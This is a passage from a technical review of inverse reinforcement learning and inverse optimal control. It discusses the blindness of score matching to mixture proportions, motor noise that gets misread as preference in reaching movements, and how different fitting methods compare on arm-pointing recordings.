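The left-hand side is the score, the direction in which actions become more probable, and a diffusion policy learns it during training. The analyst can therefore recover J from the policy, apart from an unknown constant for each state, without computing a partition function.

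In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output a cost directly and used its slope as the score, which guarantees that the scores are all slopes of a single cost. The resulting policy succeeded in 93.8% of trials on five simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy. To test the cost itself, they used it to train new controllers on two of the tasks. With the raw cost, the controllers plateaued early, partly because of the unknown constants. After the average cost of random actions in each state was subtracted, the controllers did nearly as well as ones trained with a detailed, hand-designed reward.

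Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, went on to estimate the constants and the cost of each step. They also required each demonstrated action to be slightly better than nearby alternatives, but didn't compare it with distant ones, because several actions may be equally good. One of their tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place, has two optimal routes to the pushing position. Across six tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the best of eight other methods. On the block-pushing task, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.83 for another method that also uses diffusion. The results got worse with fewer demonstrations, and a version based on flow matching, a related kind of generative model, recovered the rewards less well.

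Neither result shows that these methods get the relative cost of two separate routes right, and there is reason to doubt that they do. On either side of the pillar, the score is −25 times the distance from the mean of the group on that side, whether the groups are equal in size or one is four times as large. The proportions affect the score only within about 10 centimetres of the pillar's centre, where about 3 in a million walkers would be.

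Statisticians already know about this weakness. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching, which fits a model to the score, as "completely blind" to the relative mass of separated components. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang and Barber, 2022) compares two mixtures of the same well-separated Gaussians, one split 20:80 and the other 80:20, and reports that the standard measure of the difference between their scores is practically zero. In an experiment in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (2022), a neural network learned the shapes of two distant Gaussians almost perfectly but got their proportions wrong.

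Ji and colleagues prove that the error in the cost difference between two actions is at most the largest score error multiplied by the distance between the actions. They call the assumption of a uniformly accurate score mild, but for separated routes it requires accuracy even in the region where there are no data. At the pillar, the slopes near the centre exceed 20 per metre, so an error of 1 per metre would be small. Over the 2 metres between the groups, however, it could add up to an error of 2 in the cost difference, enough to suggest an 88:12 preference between two equally good sides.

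Diffusion training also uses heavily blurred data, in which the two groups merge, so the policy may still send the right share of walkers each way. But Ji and colleagues read off their cost where the data is barely blurred. In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) propose a remedy in which the same network also learns to classify how much noise was added to a sample. The answer does depend on the proportions, and they prove that combining this task with score matching identifies the full distribution. They tested it on Gaussian mixtures and sampling problems, and it seems worth trying on demonstrations.

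Without such a remedy, learning a cost from the score leaves the difference in depth between valleys poorly determined, which is also the main weakness of a Laplace fit at each demonstration.

### Why people split into groups

Suppose a mixture fits the pillar data exactly, with half the walkers on each side and a curvature of 25 in both valleys. It still doesn't explain why they go left or right. Each walker might be indifferent and choose afresh every time. Or half might prefer the left, perhaps because it is shadier, while the others prefer the right because it is shorter. Or the right might be better for everyone, but half the walkers learned to go left and have never tried the right.

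The pooled positions have the same distribution in all of these cases, so the mixture has the same likelihood, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish the cases. But the costs differ. Indifferent walkers give the two sides equal costs, walkers with different tastes disagree about which side costs less, and trapped walkers agree about which side costs less, though half of them take the other side. A robot choosing a route for one of these people could pick either side if the person is indifferent, would need to know the person's taste if tastes differ, and should go right if the person is trapped.

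Current methods usually assume an explanation for why people pass an obstacle on different sides. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) groups demonstrations by similarity of movement and then learns a separate reward for each group. It treats even a difference in strategy as a difference in reward, so it would explain a habit of going left as a preference for the left. Its algorithm grouped demonstrations and learned rewards better than an earlier method, without needing to know the number of groups in advance. The grouping step is useful whatever the explanation, because it makes no assumption about why people move as they do.

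*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives each group its own weights, but assumes all groups face the same constraints. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows a demonstrator to switch between several rewards during a single task, so it would interpret a walker who is indifferent between the two sides as someone whose intentions change. Kretzschmar and colleagues instead use the same path weights for everyone, which treats people with different tastes as one population with an average taste.

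Recording who made each demonstration helps explain why paths pass on both sides. People who alternate between sides are probably close to indifferent, while people who always keep to one side either prefer it or are stuck at a local optimum. An analyst can try to distinguish these last two explanations by comparing how people on each side trade clearance against effort. Different trade-offs would suggest different cost functions. Similar trade-offs are less informative, because a preference such as one for shade may not affect the shape of the path.

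An experimenter can also close the left side for a while and then reopen it, much as the treadmill experiments held people at an unfamiliar step rate. Walkers who stay on the right after it reopens may have been trapped on the left before, or they may be repeating their most recent choice, as people did in the wrist experiment. Closing the right side instead would test the second explanation. If people who used to go right now stay on the left, recent experience is determining their choice, and we can infer little about cost from the proportions on each side.

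## Motor noise mistaken for preference in reaching movements

In the pillar example, people's paths differed mainly because they passed it on different sides. Reaches to a single target also differ because of execution noise, which a maximum entropy fit wrongly treats as choice.

Suppose a person repeatedly touches a dot on a table, always aiming for its centre and caring equally about sideways errors and errors in depth. Let the cost of missing by x centimetres in one direction be ½kx², where k is the curvature. As with the pillar, the best-fitting k is one over the observed variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm sideways and 0.3 cm in depth, the estimates are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.09 ≈ 11, so the person seems to care nine times as much about sideways errors. Assuming that people are noisier or steadier overall doesn't help, because it multiplies both estimates by the same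 number.

Now suppose the person's aim also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm in both directions, and this variation does reflect how much they care. The right curvature is 1/0.04 = 25 in both directions. The total variance is 0.13 in depth and 0.05 in the other direction, which gives curvatures of 7.7 and 20. An analyst who knows the noise can subtract its variance and recover 25 in both directions. But if the analyst believes the noise in depth is 0.35 cm instead of 0.3, the subtraction leaves 0.0075, and the estimated curvature is 133.

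Subtraction also assumes that noise and preference add up, but in real reaches they interact. People correct an error during a movement if it threatens the goal and otherwise tend to leave it alone. Someone reaching for a long horizontal bar can ignore sideways errors, so where their hand lands will vary more along the bar than across it, even if the muscles are equally noisy in both directions. In that case the difference in spread does reveal a preference. To interpret it, an analyst needs a model of the noise and of how the person responds to that noise.

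### Noise that grows with the command

Stronger muscle commands produce larger random errors, called signal-dependent noise. If the standard deviation of this noise is 20% of the command, commands of 1 and 10 have standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. Maximum entropy estimates curvature as the inverse of the variance, which gives 1/0.04 = 25 and 1/4 = 0.25, so the person appears to care a hundred times less about accuracy when making the larger movement. Pooling equal numbers of both movements gives an average variance of 2.02 and a curvature of about 0.5, which is wrong for both movements.

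The same thing happens within a single reach, because commands are larger while the arm speeds up and slows down than in between. An analyst who lets the cost weights change during the movement could mistake this pattern for a preference that weakens whenever the muscles work hard.

### How noise changes the best plan

Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert argued in 1998 that signal-dependent noise also determines which movement is best. If noise didn't depend on the command, the fastest movement would be the most accurate, since errors would have less time to build up. But faster movements need larger commands, which are noisier. Harris and Wolpert proposed that people choose the commands that make the final position of the eye or hand least variable for a given movement duration.

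This leads to smooth movements because dividing a movement evenly among several commands reduces the error. If the commands must add up to 10 cm and the noise in each is 20% of its size, a single command of 10 gives an error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Four commands of 7, 1, 1 and 1 reduce it to 1.44 cm, and four equal commands of 2.5 reduce it to 1 cm. The variance is proportional to the sum of the squared commands, which is also the usual formula for effort. In Harris and Wolpert's model of the arm, the variance is a similar sum, but each squared command is weighted by how strongly it still affects the hand at the end of the movement.

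Harris and Wolpert's theory reproduced several well-known features of movement without penalising jerk or effort. It predicted bell-shaped speed curves for reaching that barely changed when they halved or doubled the arm's inertia, its viscosity or the response times of the muscles. It also predicted that movements to smaller or more distant targets take longer. For drawing an ellipse, it predicted that speed would vary with the radius of curvature raised to the power 0.32, close to the one-third found in experiments. Minimising squared jerk also produces bell-shaped speed curves, so an analyst whose model has a jerk feature and no noise can fit ordinary reaches well and conclude that people value smoothness for its own sake.

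*Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of models of movement, says that signal-dependent noise provides a unifying cost for eye and arm movements, but that finding one cost for a large repertoire of movements is still a challenge. People also don't always avoid noise, as de Rugy and colleagues found with the noisy wrist muscle.

### Noise that looks like effort

Harris and Wolpert's commands were fixed in advance, but people also use feedback. *Stochastic optimal control and estimation methods adapted to the noise characteristics of the sensorimotor system* (Todorov, 2005) gives a method for computing nearly optimal feedback under signal-dependent noise. A one-command version shows how an analyst can confuse noise with effort.

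Suppose a person wants to move their hand a distance D with a single command u. Noise changes the actual movement to u(1 + cε), where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The person pays q times the squared miss plus r times the squared command. On average, the cost is

q(u − D)² + qc²u² + ru².

The noise has added a term in u² that looks just like the effort term. The best command is

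u = D / (1 + c² + r/q).

With noise of 20% and no dislike of effort, a person aiming for a target 10 cm away does best with a command of 10/1.04 ≈ 9.6 cm, because the reduction in noise outweighs falling slightly short. An analyst who leaves noise out of the model will attribute the shortfall to an effort weight r/q of 0.04, though the true weight is zero. If the true weight were 0.04, the analyst would estimate 0.08.

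If an engineer gave the inferred cost to a robot with precise motors, the robot would still stop 4 mm short of the target, even though it has no motor noise to compensate for.

The 20% figure exaggerates the problem for a single command. Harris and Wolpert cite 10 to 25% for individual motor neurons, but in one simulation they assumed only 1% for a whole muscle, because the errors of its many neurons partly cancel. Even small noise can determine the shape of a movement if nothing else in the cost favours one shape over another. In their theory, changing the percentage multiplies the variance of every possible movement by the same factor, so the best movement for a given duration stays the same.

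In *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) identify when noise affects the average movement. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and constant noise, the average movement depends only on the cost, so an analyst can average many reaches and ignore the noise. If the noise grows with the motor command, the average movement also depends on the noise, and averaging no longer removes its influence.

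### Modelling the person and the experimenter

In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) develop a method for inferring costs under signal-dependent noise. They distinguish between two inference problems. The person moving must use unreliable senses to estimate where their hand is, and the experimenter must use the recorded movement to infer what the person wants.

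Their model of the person has two equations. The state x contains quantities such as the position and speed of the hand, u is the motor command, and y is what the person senses:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + constant noise + ε(t)Cu(t)

y(t) = Hx(t) + constant noise + η(t)Dx(t)

The matrices A, B and H describe the arm and the senses. The last term of each equation is signal-dependent noise, so motor errors grow with the size of the command and sensory errors with the size of what the person is sensing.

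The person never knows x exactly, so they keep an estimate b, which Schultheis and colleagues call a belief. They update b by predicting the next state and then correcting the prediction by a fraction K of the difference between what they sense and what they expected to sense. They choose the command u = −Lb. The best K and the best L can be computed separately when the noise is constant, but each depends on the other when the noise is signal-dependent, so Todorov's method alternates between computing K and L until both stop changing. The formula for L contains the effort weight plus a term for the motor noise, as in the one-command example.

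The experimenter sees the state x, or perhaps only the position of the hand, but not the person's sensations, beliefs or commands. To calculate how probable a recorded reach is under a given set of cost weights, Schultheis and colleagues go through the reach one time step at a time. At each step they start with a Gaussian distribution over what the person might believe, and use it to predict the next state and the next belief together. They score the weights by the probability this prediction assigned to the state that occurred, then use that state to update the distribution over beliefs. For example, if the hand speeds up unexpectedly, the person probably believed that the target was still some way off. The estimate is the set of weights that makes the recorded reaches jointly most probable.

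The motor noise multiplies a random number by a command that depends on the uncertain belief. The product of two Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian, so Schultheis and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. In their reaching model, this approximation hardly changed the predicted distribution of movements. On a measure where zero means that two distributions are identical, the difference from a simulation without the approximation was 0.0016. Replacing the signal-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average size gave a difference of 6.05.

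### Recovery from simulated and recorded reaches

Schultheis and colleagues first tested the method on simulated reaches with one joint. The cost combined the squared distance from the target at the end of the movement with three terms whose weights they wanted to recover: effort throughout, and speed and force at the end. They varied the true weights, simulated 100 reaches for each combination and repeated this ten times. They compared the method with one version that left out signal-dependent noise and another that replaced it with constant noise of the correct average size.

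The root mean squared error in the logarithm of the weights was 0.027 for the full method, 1.766 for the first alternative and 0.702 for the second. If these are natural logarithms, typical estimates were off by about 3%, a factor of nearly 6 and a factor of 2, respectively. The second alternative took its average noise level from simulations with the true weights, an advantage it wouldn't have with real data. It still did much worse than the full method, for the same reason that a pooled variance was wrong for both the small and the large movement.

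When the experimenters gave the method only the hand's position, the error for the effort weight rose to 0.040, and the errors for the final speed and force weights to 0.11 and 0.26. Reaches simulated with these less accurate weights had nearly the same positions as the originals, so Schultheis and colleagues suspect that position alone leaves the weights ambiguous. An analyst could therefore reproduce the recorded paths well and still be wrong about the cost function.

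These tests show how large the error can be if an analyst ignores signal-dependent noise. They don't show that the full method works on real movements, because the simulated people followed exactly the model the method assumes.

Schultheis and colleagues analysed recorded reaches only from a rhesus monkey, which moved its hand from a central position to one of the surrounding targets and held it there for a reward. They used the sideways component of its reaches to the right. They judged by eye that simulations with the inferred weights resembled the monkey's movements and had similar speeds and accelerations, but they didn't report how well a model without signal-dependent noise would have fitted. Nobody knows the monkey's true cost function, so the comparison tests the predicted movements but not the weights.

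### A check against a separate measurement

Two of the same researchers, Straub and Rothkopf (2022), later applied a related method to recordings of people, with constant instead of signal-dependent noise. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* reanalysed an experiment in which three people used a mouse to follow a blob that moved randomly across a screen. The same people had also taken a conventional test of how precisely they could see the blob's position, which provided an independent measurement of one quantity in the model. Such measurements are rare in inverse optimal control.

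The simplest model attributed all tracking errors to poor vision. For the five easier levels of contrast, it estimated visual uncertainty at 3.46 times the value from the conventional test. A fuller model included motor noise, a cost of moving the mouse, and the possibility that people had wrong ideas about how the blob moved, and its estimate was 2.39 times the conventional value. The omitted noise and costs distorted an estimate of perception here rather than a preference, but for the same reason. The simplest model attributed the variation they caused to the one factor it included.

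The original article gave these ratios as 1.73 and 1.20, which would have made the fuller model nearly accurate. The 2024 *Correction* explains that the code had multiplied the conventional measurements by √2 instead of dividing them by it. With the corrected figures, the fuller model removes less than half of the excess. The fuller model predicted the tracking data far better than the simplest model for all three people, so predicting the data better didn't mean that its estimates were right. The two tests may also measure slightly different things, since conventional tests of vision often disagree with one another.

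### Arms with nonlinear dynamics

A real arm has nonlinear dynamics, because the effect of a torque depends on the angles of the joints. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, extended the method to such cases. For each time step, they first estimate the command that would best explain the recorded change of state if there were no noise. They then approximate the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around the recorded movement. With this approximation, they compute an approximate controller in one backward pass through the movement and track the person's belief in one forward pass. They use the estimated commands only to make the approximation, and still treat the actual commands as unknown when they calculate the probability of the recorded movement.

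The model can also include some randomness in the person's choices, in addition to motor and sensory noise. This randomness comes from the maximum causal entropy model, a version of the maximum entropy model for people who act step by step without knowing the outcomes of future random events. Straub and colleagues used maximum causal entropy alone as their baseline, giving it the estimated commands but no model of the person's sensory uncertainty.

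They compared the methods on four simulated tasks. For each task they drew 100 sets of parameters and simulated 50 movements per set. The four parameters to recover were the weights on effort and final speed and the amounts of motor and sensory noise. The table gives the median relative error, where 0.11 means that an estimate was off by 11%.

| Simulated task | Method of Straub and colleagues | Maximum causal entropy |
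|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The new method was clearly better on every task. But each median combines costs and noise levels, and the baseline was worst at estimating noise, something maximum causal entropy methods normally don't attempt. The table therefore overstates how wrong an analyst would be about the costs alone.

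### Seeking light to see better

Straub and colleagues also tested whether the method could distinguish a preference from a need for information. A simulated agent had to reach a target in the dark part of a room with a light on the other side. The agent's errors in sensing its own position grew in proportion to its distance from the light. Its cost included its final distance from the target, its effort, and c times its squared distance from the light, so a positive c represents a preference for being near the light.

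In the main example, c was zero, so the agent had no preference for being near the light. It still went towards the light first to find out its own position, then turned back to the target. From 100 such paths, the new method correctly inferred that c was close to zero and that the agent's senses were unreliable in the dark. The baseline could not represent unreliable senses and inferred that the agent liked being near the light. A robot with good sensors that used the baseline's inferred cost function would make an unnecessary detour.

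The baseline mistakes uncertainty for preference in this example, but a larger test in the appendix doesn't show that it generally does. Across 100 sets of parameters, the two methods estimated c about equally well. The baseline located the target more accurately, and the new method was better only at estimating the sensory noise. But all of these agents had a c of at least 0.01, so none was completely indifferent to light, as the agent in the example was. The researchers also found that adding a liking for light barely changed the path of an agent that was already going to the light for information. No method can reliably distinguish two cost functions using only the path if both produce nearly the same one.

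### What the methods still assume

The first requirement is a correct model of the noise. In the one-command reach, an analyst who assumes 10% noise when the true figure is 20% will attribute only a quarter of the shortfall to noise and the rest to an effort weight of 0.03. Schultheis and colleagues took the noise levels as known in their examples and inferred only the costs, though their method can in principle estimate the noise too, as the 2023 method does. Karg and colleagues also estimate it, by adjusting costs and noise in turn until the model matches both the average movement and its variability. They tested this approach on simulations, and the analyst still has to know which kinds of noise are present. In *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control*, Karg, Hess and colleagues (2023) made the calculation nearly 33 times faster and proved that their algorithm converges.

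Such models could help a robot assist people's movements without suppressing their natural variation. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) proposes an experiment to test whether people notice when a robot does this. The researchers had fitted a model to one person and simulated that person working with the robot, but had not yet run the experiment with real users.

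These methods also assume that people respond to their own noise almost optimally, so although modelling the noise removes one false preference, it can create another if the person hasn't adapted to the noise. Suppose the person in the one-command reach has 20% noise but ignores it and always aims for the full 10 cm. An analyst who knows the noise level expects them to aim for 9.6 cm, and can explain the extra distance only with an effort weight of −0.04, as if the person enjoyed effort. Analysing the people who went on using a noisy wrist muscle would lead to a similar error.

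Mistaken beliefs cause further ambiguity. Someone who stops short of a target may be avoiding noise or effort, or may think that the target is nearer than it is. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, study this problem for single actions such as throwing a ball at a target. They train a neural network to predict the best action for any combination of beliefs, costs and noise. With this network, finding all the combinations that could explain a person's behaviour takes about ten seconds for a typical set of 60 trials. Finding them all is useful because a single best estimate would not show that a belief and a cost can each explain the same data.

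The 2023 method is local because it makes its approximation around one recorded movement. It can allow for the wobble of a person's hand within a valley but can't explain why the person is in that valley. Straub and colleagues also warn that it will probably be inaccurate when a person's belief has several peaks, for example if they think a target is in one of two places. The Gaussian approximation would put the belief somewhere between the two, much as a single Gaussian put the walkers inside the pillar.

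*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes inverse optimal control as highly sensitive to errors in modelling and in measuring movement, and questions whether a single universal cost is realistic. Analysts who instead allow several costs, or costs that change over time, have even more reason to model the noise, because flexible weights can fit more of it.

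An experimenter could distinguish some of these explanations by changing the reward for accuracy. In the one-command reach, if that reward doubles, a person who stops short only because of noise should still aim for 9.6 cm, because doubling q doesn't change the best command when r is zero. A person who stops short because of effort should move closer, to 9.8 cm. With 20% noise, the experimenter would need about 850 reaches at each reward level for that difference to be twice its standard error. Measuring the person's noise separately, for instance from how unsteadily they hold a constant force, would probably take less time.

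## Arm-pointing data fitted in several ways

Researchers have fitted costs to one set of arm-pointing recordings in several ways and disagree about which cost matters most. The recordings come from *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (2011), in which Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues concluded that people combine low energy use with smooth joint motion. One analysis published in 2026 found that joint acceleration mattered most, and another from that year found that distance from the target did. The analyses used different candidate costs and different criteria for a good fit.

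### Pointing at a bar

Berret and colleagues asked 20 seated people to look at a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, close their eyes and quickly touch it with a fingertip. Participants could touch the bar at any height. Each made 20 movements from each of five starting postures, so the group made 2,000 movements in all.

Pointing to a bar makes it easier to tell candidate costs apart than pointing to a single target does. Minimising hand jerk and minimising torque change predict similar paths between two points but different paths to a bar, partly because each cost also determines where on the bar the hand should land. People preferred certain landing heights, which depended on their starting posture.

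The eight candidate costs were hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque, torque change, energy (the absolute mechanical work done at the joints), motor command, and a measure of path length based on kinetic energy. For each person, the researchers looked for one set of weights that explained the average paths from all five postures. On average, energy made up about 40% of the total fitted cost, and joint acceleration and jerk together about 35%. For 15 of the 20 people, the cost was essentially a mixture of energy and joint acceleration.

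Berret and colleagues then used the same mixture of costs for everyone and compared it with each cost alone. From two of the postures, people's hand paths arched slightly above a straight line. Energy alone predicted too high an arch, and joint acceleration alone predicted a path that sagged below the line. The mixture came closest to the recorded paths overall, but joint acceleration alone was better at predicting the landing height, with an error of about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy.

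Two people landed at unusually variable heights. Their fitted costs contained no energy term, and their path errors were 6.1 and 6.2 cm, compared with a group average of 3.6 cm. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the two were minimising a different cost from the others. But a third person had an error of 6.5 cm, and the average path of someone who points all along the bar may not resemble any movement they intended.

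### Two-level fitting

Berret and colleagues used two-level fitting, which places one optimization inside another. The outer level proposes weights w. The inner level solves the forward problem to find the trajectory τ(w) with the lowest cost under those weights. The outer level then adjusts w to bring τ(w) closer to the recorded trajectory τ*:

minimise over w: distance(τ(w), τ*), where τ(w) minimises C_w(τ).

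Only the ratios between weights affect τ(w), so the analyst fixes one weight at 1. The method's main advantage is that it scores weights directly by how well they reproduce the movement. Its main drawback is that it is slow, because every set of trial weights needs new forward solutions. Berret and colleagues had to solve roughly 10,000 forward problems.

The inner level also contains the assumption about the demonstrator. The formula compares the recording with a global optimum, but most solvers return a local one that depends on their starting point. Take the invented two-valley cost from earlier and add a penalty on positive u:

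C(u) = (u² − 1)² + wu.

Suppose the true w is 0.5, and a person is stuck in the costlier valley on the right but reaches its lowest point, at u ≈ 0.93. If the inner solver starts from the recording, it stays in the right-hand valley, and its prediction matches the recording when w = 0.5. If the solver always finds the global optimum, any positive w puts the prediction in the left-hand valley, almost two units from the recording. The best fit is then a w just below zero, which predicts u ≈ 1. The analyst would conclude that the person doesn't mind positive u, and the prediction error of 0.07 would be too small to reveal the mistake.

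A solver that starts from a fixed guess, such as a straight line, may converge to either local minimum and may switch between them as the weights change. Analysts who use two-level fitting should therefore report how they initialized the inner solver. Berret and colleagues restarted their outer search from random weights and got similar answers. These restarts test whether other weights fit better, but not whether the inner solver missed a lower-cost trajectory. They also checked their solver against a second method, but that method relies on necessary conditions that a local optimum can also satisfy. They acknowledge that local minima are hard to avoid in such problems.

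### Fitting the optimality equations

KKT-residual fitting avoids the forward problem. At a constrained optimum, the slope of the cost may be nonzero only where constraints balance it:

∇C_w(τ) + Σ νᵢ∇hᵢ(τ) + Σ λⱼ∇gⱼ(τ) = 0, with λⱼ ≥ 0 and λⱼgⱼ(τ) = 0.

The equations hᵢ(τ) = 0 represent the dynamics, and the inequalities gⱼ(τ) ≤ 0 represent limits such as maximum torque. The multipliers νᵢ and λⱼ measure how strongly each constraint offsets the slope of the cost. The last condition makes λⱼ zero for any limit that the movement doesn't reach. For the hurried driver, the throttle limit's multiplier accounts for the remaining slope.

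The analyst inserts the recording into these equations and chooses the weights and multipliers that bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, this is a least-squares regression, which a computer can solve quickly. Fixing one weight, or the sum of the weights, rules out the all-zero solution.

In the two-valley example, the slope at u = 0.93 is zero when w = 0.5, so the method recovers the correct w without comparing the valleys. But like the slope-only criterion of Qiu and colleagues, it accepts any stationary point, so a recording at u ≈ 0.13, on top of the ridge, also gives w = 0.5. The method therefore assumes even less than local optimality.

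Noise still makes it hard to tell which limits were active. One fix is to treat a recording that exceeds a limit as lying exactly on that limit. Rickenbach and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when a limit was active but noise puts the recording on the permitted side. They instead replace each limit with an approximate penalty for exceeding it, so the analyst doesn't have to classify each limit as strictly active or inactive. This worked better than the usual approach in simulations of three systems with noisy demonstrations.

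### Errors that more data cannot remove

Even without limits, measurement noise can bias a KKT-residual fit. In an invented example, a person reaches towards a target 10 cm away and dislikes effort, so the cost of reaching x centimetres is

(x − 10)² + wx².

If w is 0.25, the best reach is 10/1.25 = 8 cm. The person makes this reach every time, but the sensor adds an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 cm. For a recorded reach y, half the slope of the cost is (1 + w)y − 10. Over many recordings, the average square of this quantity is

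(8(1 + w) − 10)² + 4(1 + w)².

The first term is zero at the true weight. The second term comes from the noise and shrinks as w falls, so understating w can reduce the residual. The sum is smallest at w ≈ 0.18, and more recordings only make the analyst more confident in this wrong estimate. If the sensor error had a standard deviation of 4 cm, the estimate would be exactly zero, which would imply that the person didn't mind effort.

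Two-level fitting predicts a reach of 10/(1 + w) cm and compares it with the recordings, which average 8 cm. This correctly gives w = 0.25. Averaging the recordings before a KKT-residual fit would also work here, but it can't be done when every movement has a different start and target.

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that this is a general problem. Even when the optimisation problem is convex and the true weights are identifiable, a well-known KKT-residual method and a related method can converge to the wrong weights as the amount of noisy data grows without limit. Both methods minimise how suboptimal the recordings appear, whereas the noise shifts the recordings themselves. Aswani and colleagues also proved that two-level fitting with squared distances converges to the right weights under certain conditions, including that the noise averages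 zero and doesn't depend on the situation.

This accuracy requires more computation. The inverse problem with noisy data is NP-hard even when the forward problem is convex, and one of the two algorithms that Aswani and colleagues propose is practical only for up to about four or five unknown parameters. *3DIOC* (2024), which concerns linear systems, therefore recommends KKT-based fitting for noiseless data and two-level fitting for noisy data.

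The convergence proof doesn't cover people who are stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. It assumes a convex problem, where every local optimum is also global, and noise that averages out, but a person who always takes the costlier route deviates consistently. Execution noise can also violate the proof's conditions, because people may change their average movement to allow for it.

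### Requiring the prediction to be optimal

Single-level fitting also uses the KKT equations, but applies them to a predicted trajectory instead of the recording. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) search jointly for the weights and a prediction that satisfies the equations exactly while staying as close as possible to the recording. A noisy recording therefore doesn't have to look optimal.

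Bečanović and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm, using five cost functions based on those of Berret and colleagues. They added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint angle in a single reach. The method took an average of 0.55 seconds, compared with 8.24 seconds for two-level fitting, and its predicted trajectories stayed close to the true ones. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which KKT-residual fitting produced large errors with only 0.1 degrees of noise. They add that researchers who use KKT residuals rarely solve the forward problem afterwards to check whether the fitted weights reproduce the movement.

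At some noise levels, the fit reproduced the true trajectory but not the true weights. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to similar features, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, because the fit can substitute one for another with little effect on the movement. They used one reach for each fit and expect more data to help.

The prediction can also be any stationary point, including the top of a ridge. This didn't happen in the simulations, but the conditions were favourable. The arm's dynamics were linear, most of the costs were convex, and there were no limits on torque or joint angle. The search also started from a solution to the forward problem, which probably helped keep it in a valley.

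Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, tried a related method on some of the bar-pointing data. They kept the two levels but calculated how the optimal trajectory changes with the weights, and used this to work out which way to adjust the weights at the outer level. They analysed one movement from each posture by one randomly chosen person. Their method took 27 seconds on average, compared with 100 for ordinary two-level fitting. Both methods predicted the joint angles to within about 4 degrees, except from the fifth posture, where the errors were 8.7 and 19.9 degrees.

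Dahmani and colleagues' candidate costs included the hand's distance from the bar throughout the movement, and both methods gave this cost the largest weight for four of the five movements. Berret and colleagues didn't include it, since in their model the bar mattered only at the end of the movement. The cost that appears dominant can therefore depend on which candidates are included, and the two results don't directly contradict each other. For the remaining movement, the two methods gave different weights, which Dahmani and colleagues interpret as a sign of several local minima.

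### Weights that change during a movement

People may care about different things at different moments, such as moving quickly at first and stopping precisely at the end. In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues refitted recordings of 15 of the people with weights that could change during the movement. Their algorithm, which repeatedly adds its own best trajectory to the set of alternatives, divided each movement into windows of two samples and gave each window its own weights for seven costs.

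This adds many weights. The movements lasted about 0.7 seconds, and Berret and colleagues recorded 100 frames a second. If the refit used every frame, a typical movement has 35 windows and therefore 245 weights, compared with seven if the weights are constant. Local optimality of a two-joint arm gives one condition for each joint torque at each sample, or about 140 conditions per movement. With more weights than conditions, many different sets of weights might explain the same movement, although requiring that no weight be negative rules some of them out.

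Mehrdad and colleagues fitted costs in three ways: one for each person and posture, one for each person, and one for everyone. The table gives the average joint-angle error in degrees. The baseline uses constant weights from Berret and colleagues' two-level fit. The last row is a simple average of the five posture rows.

| Starting posture | Baseline | Each person and posture | Each person | Everyone |
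|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.16 | 8.51 | 9.10 | 7.83 |
| 2 | 11.95 | 7.47 | 11.17 | 11.17 |
| 3 | 20.21 | 12.11 | 17.44 | 18.04 |
| 4 | 14.56 | 9.43 | 11.26 | 10.86 |
| 5 | 15.45 | 11.17 | 13.57 | 14.77 |
| All, as reported | 15.44 | 9.59 | 11.17 | 11.17 |
| All, recalculated | 15.67 | 9.74 | 12.51 | 12.53 |

The most specific costs reduced the reported error from 15.44 to 9.59 degrees. For the two more general models, Mehrdad and colleagues report a reduction of about 27%, based on an overall error of 11.17 degrees. That figure looks like a copying error, because the two models have identical overall figures, even for the separate joints, and these also match the first model's figures for the fifth posture. The posture rows imply an overall error of about 12.5 degrees, an improvement of about 20%. For the cost shared by everyone, more than half of that improvement comes from the first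 posture.

Comparison with the baseline is also a weak test of whether changing weights are needed. Berret and colleagues chose the baseline's weights to reproduce the shape of the hand's path, not the joint angles over time, and used the same weights for all five postures. The most specific model therefore differs from the baseline in two ways besides its changing weights.

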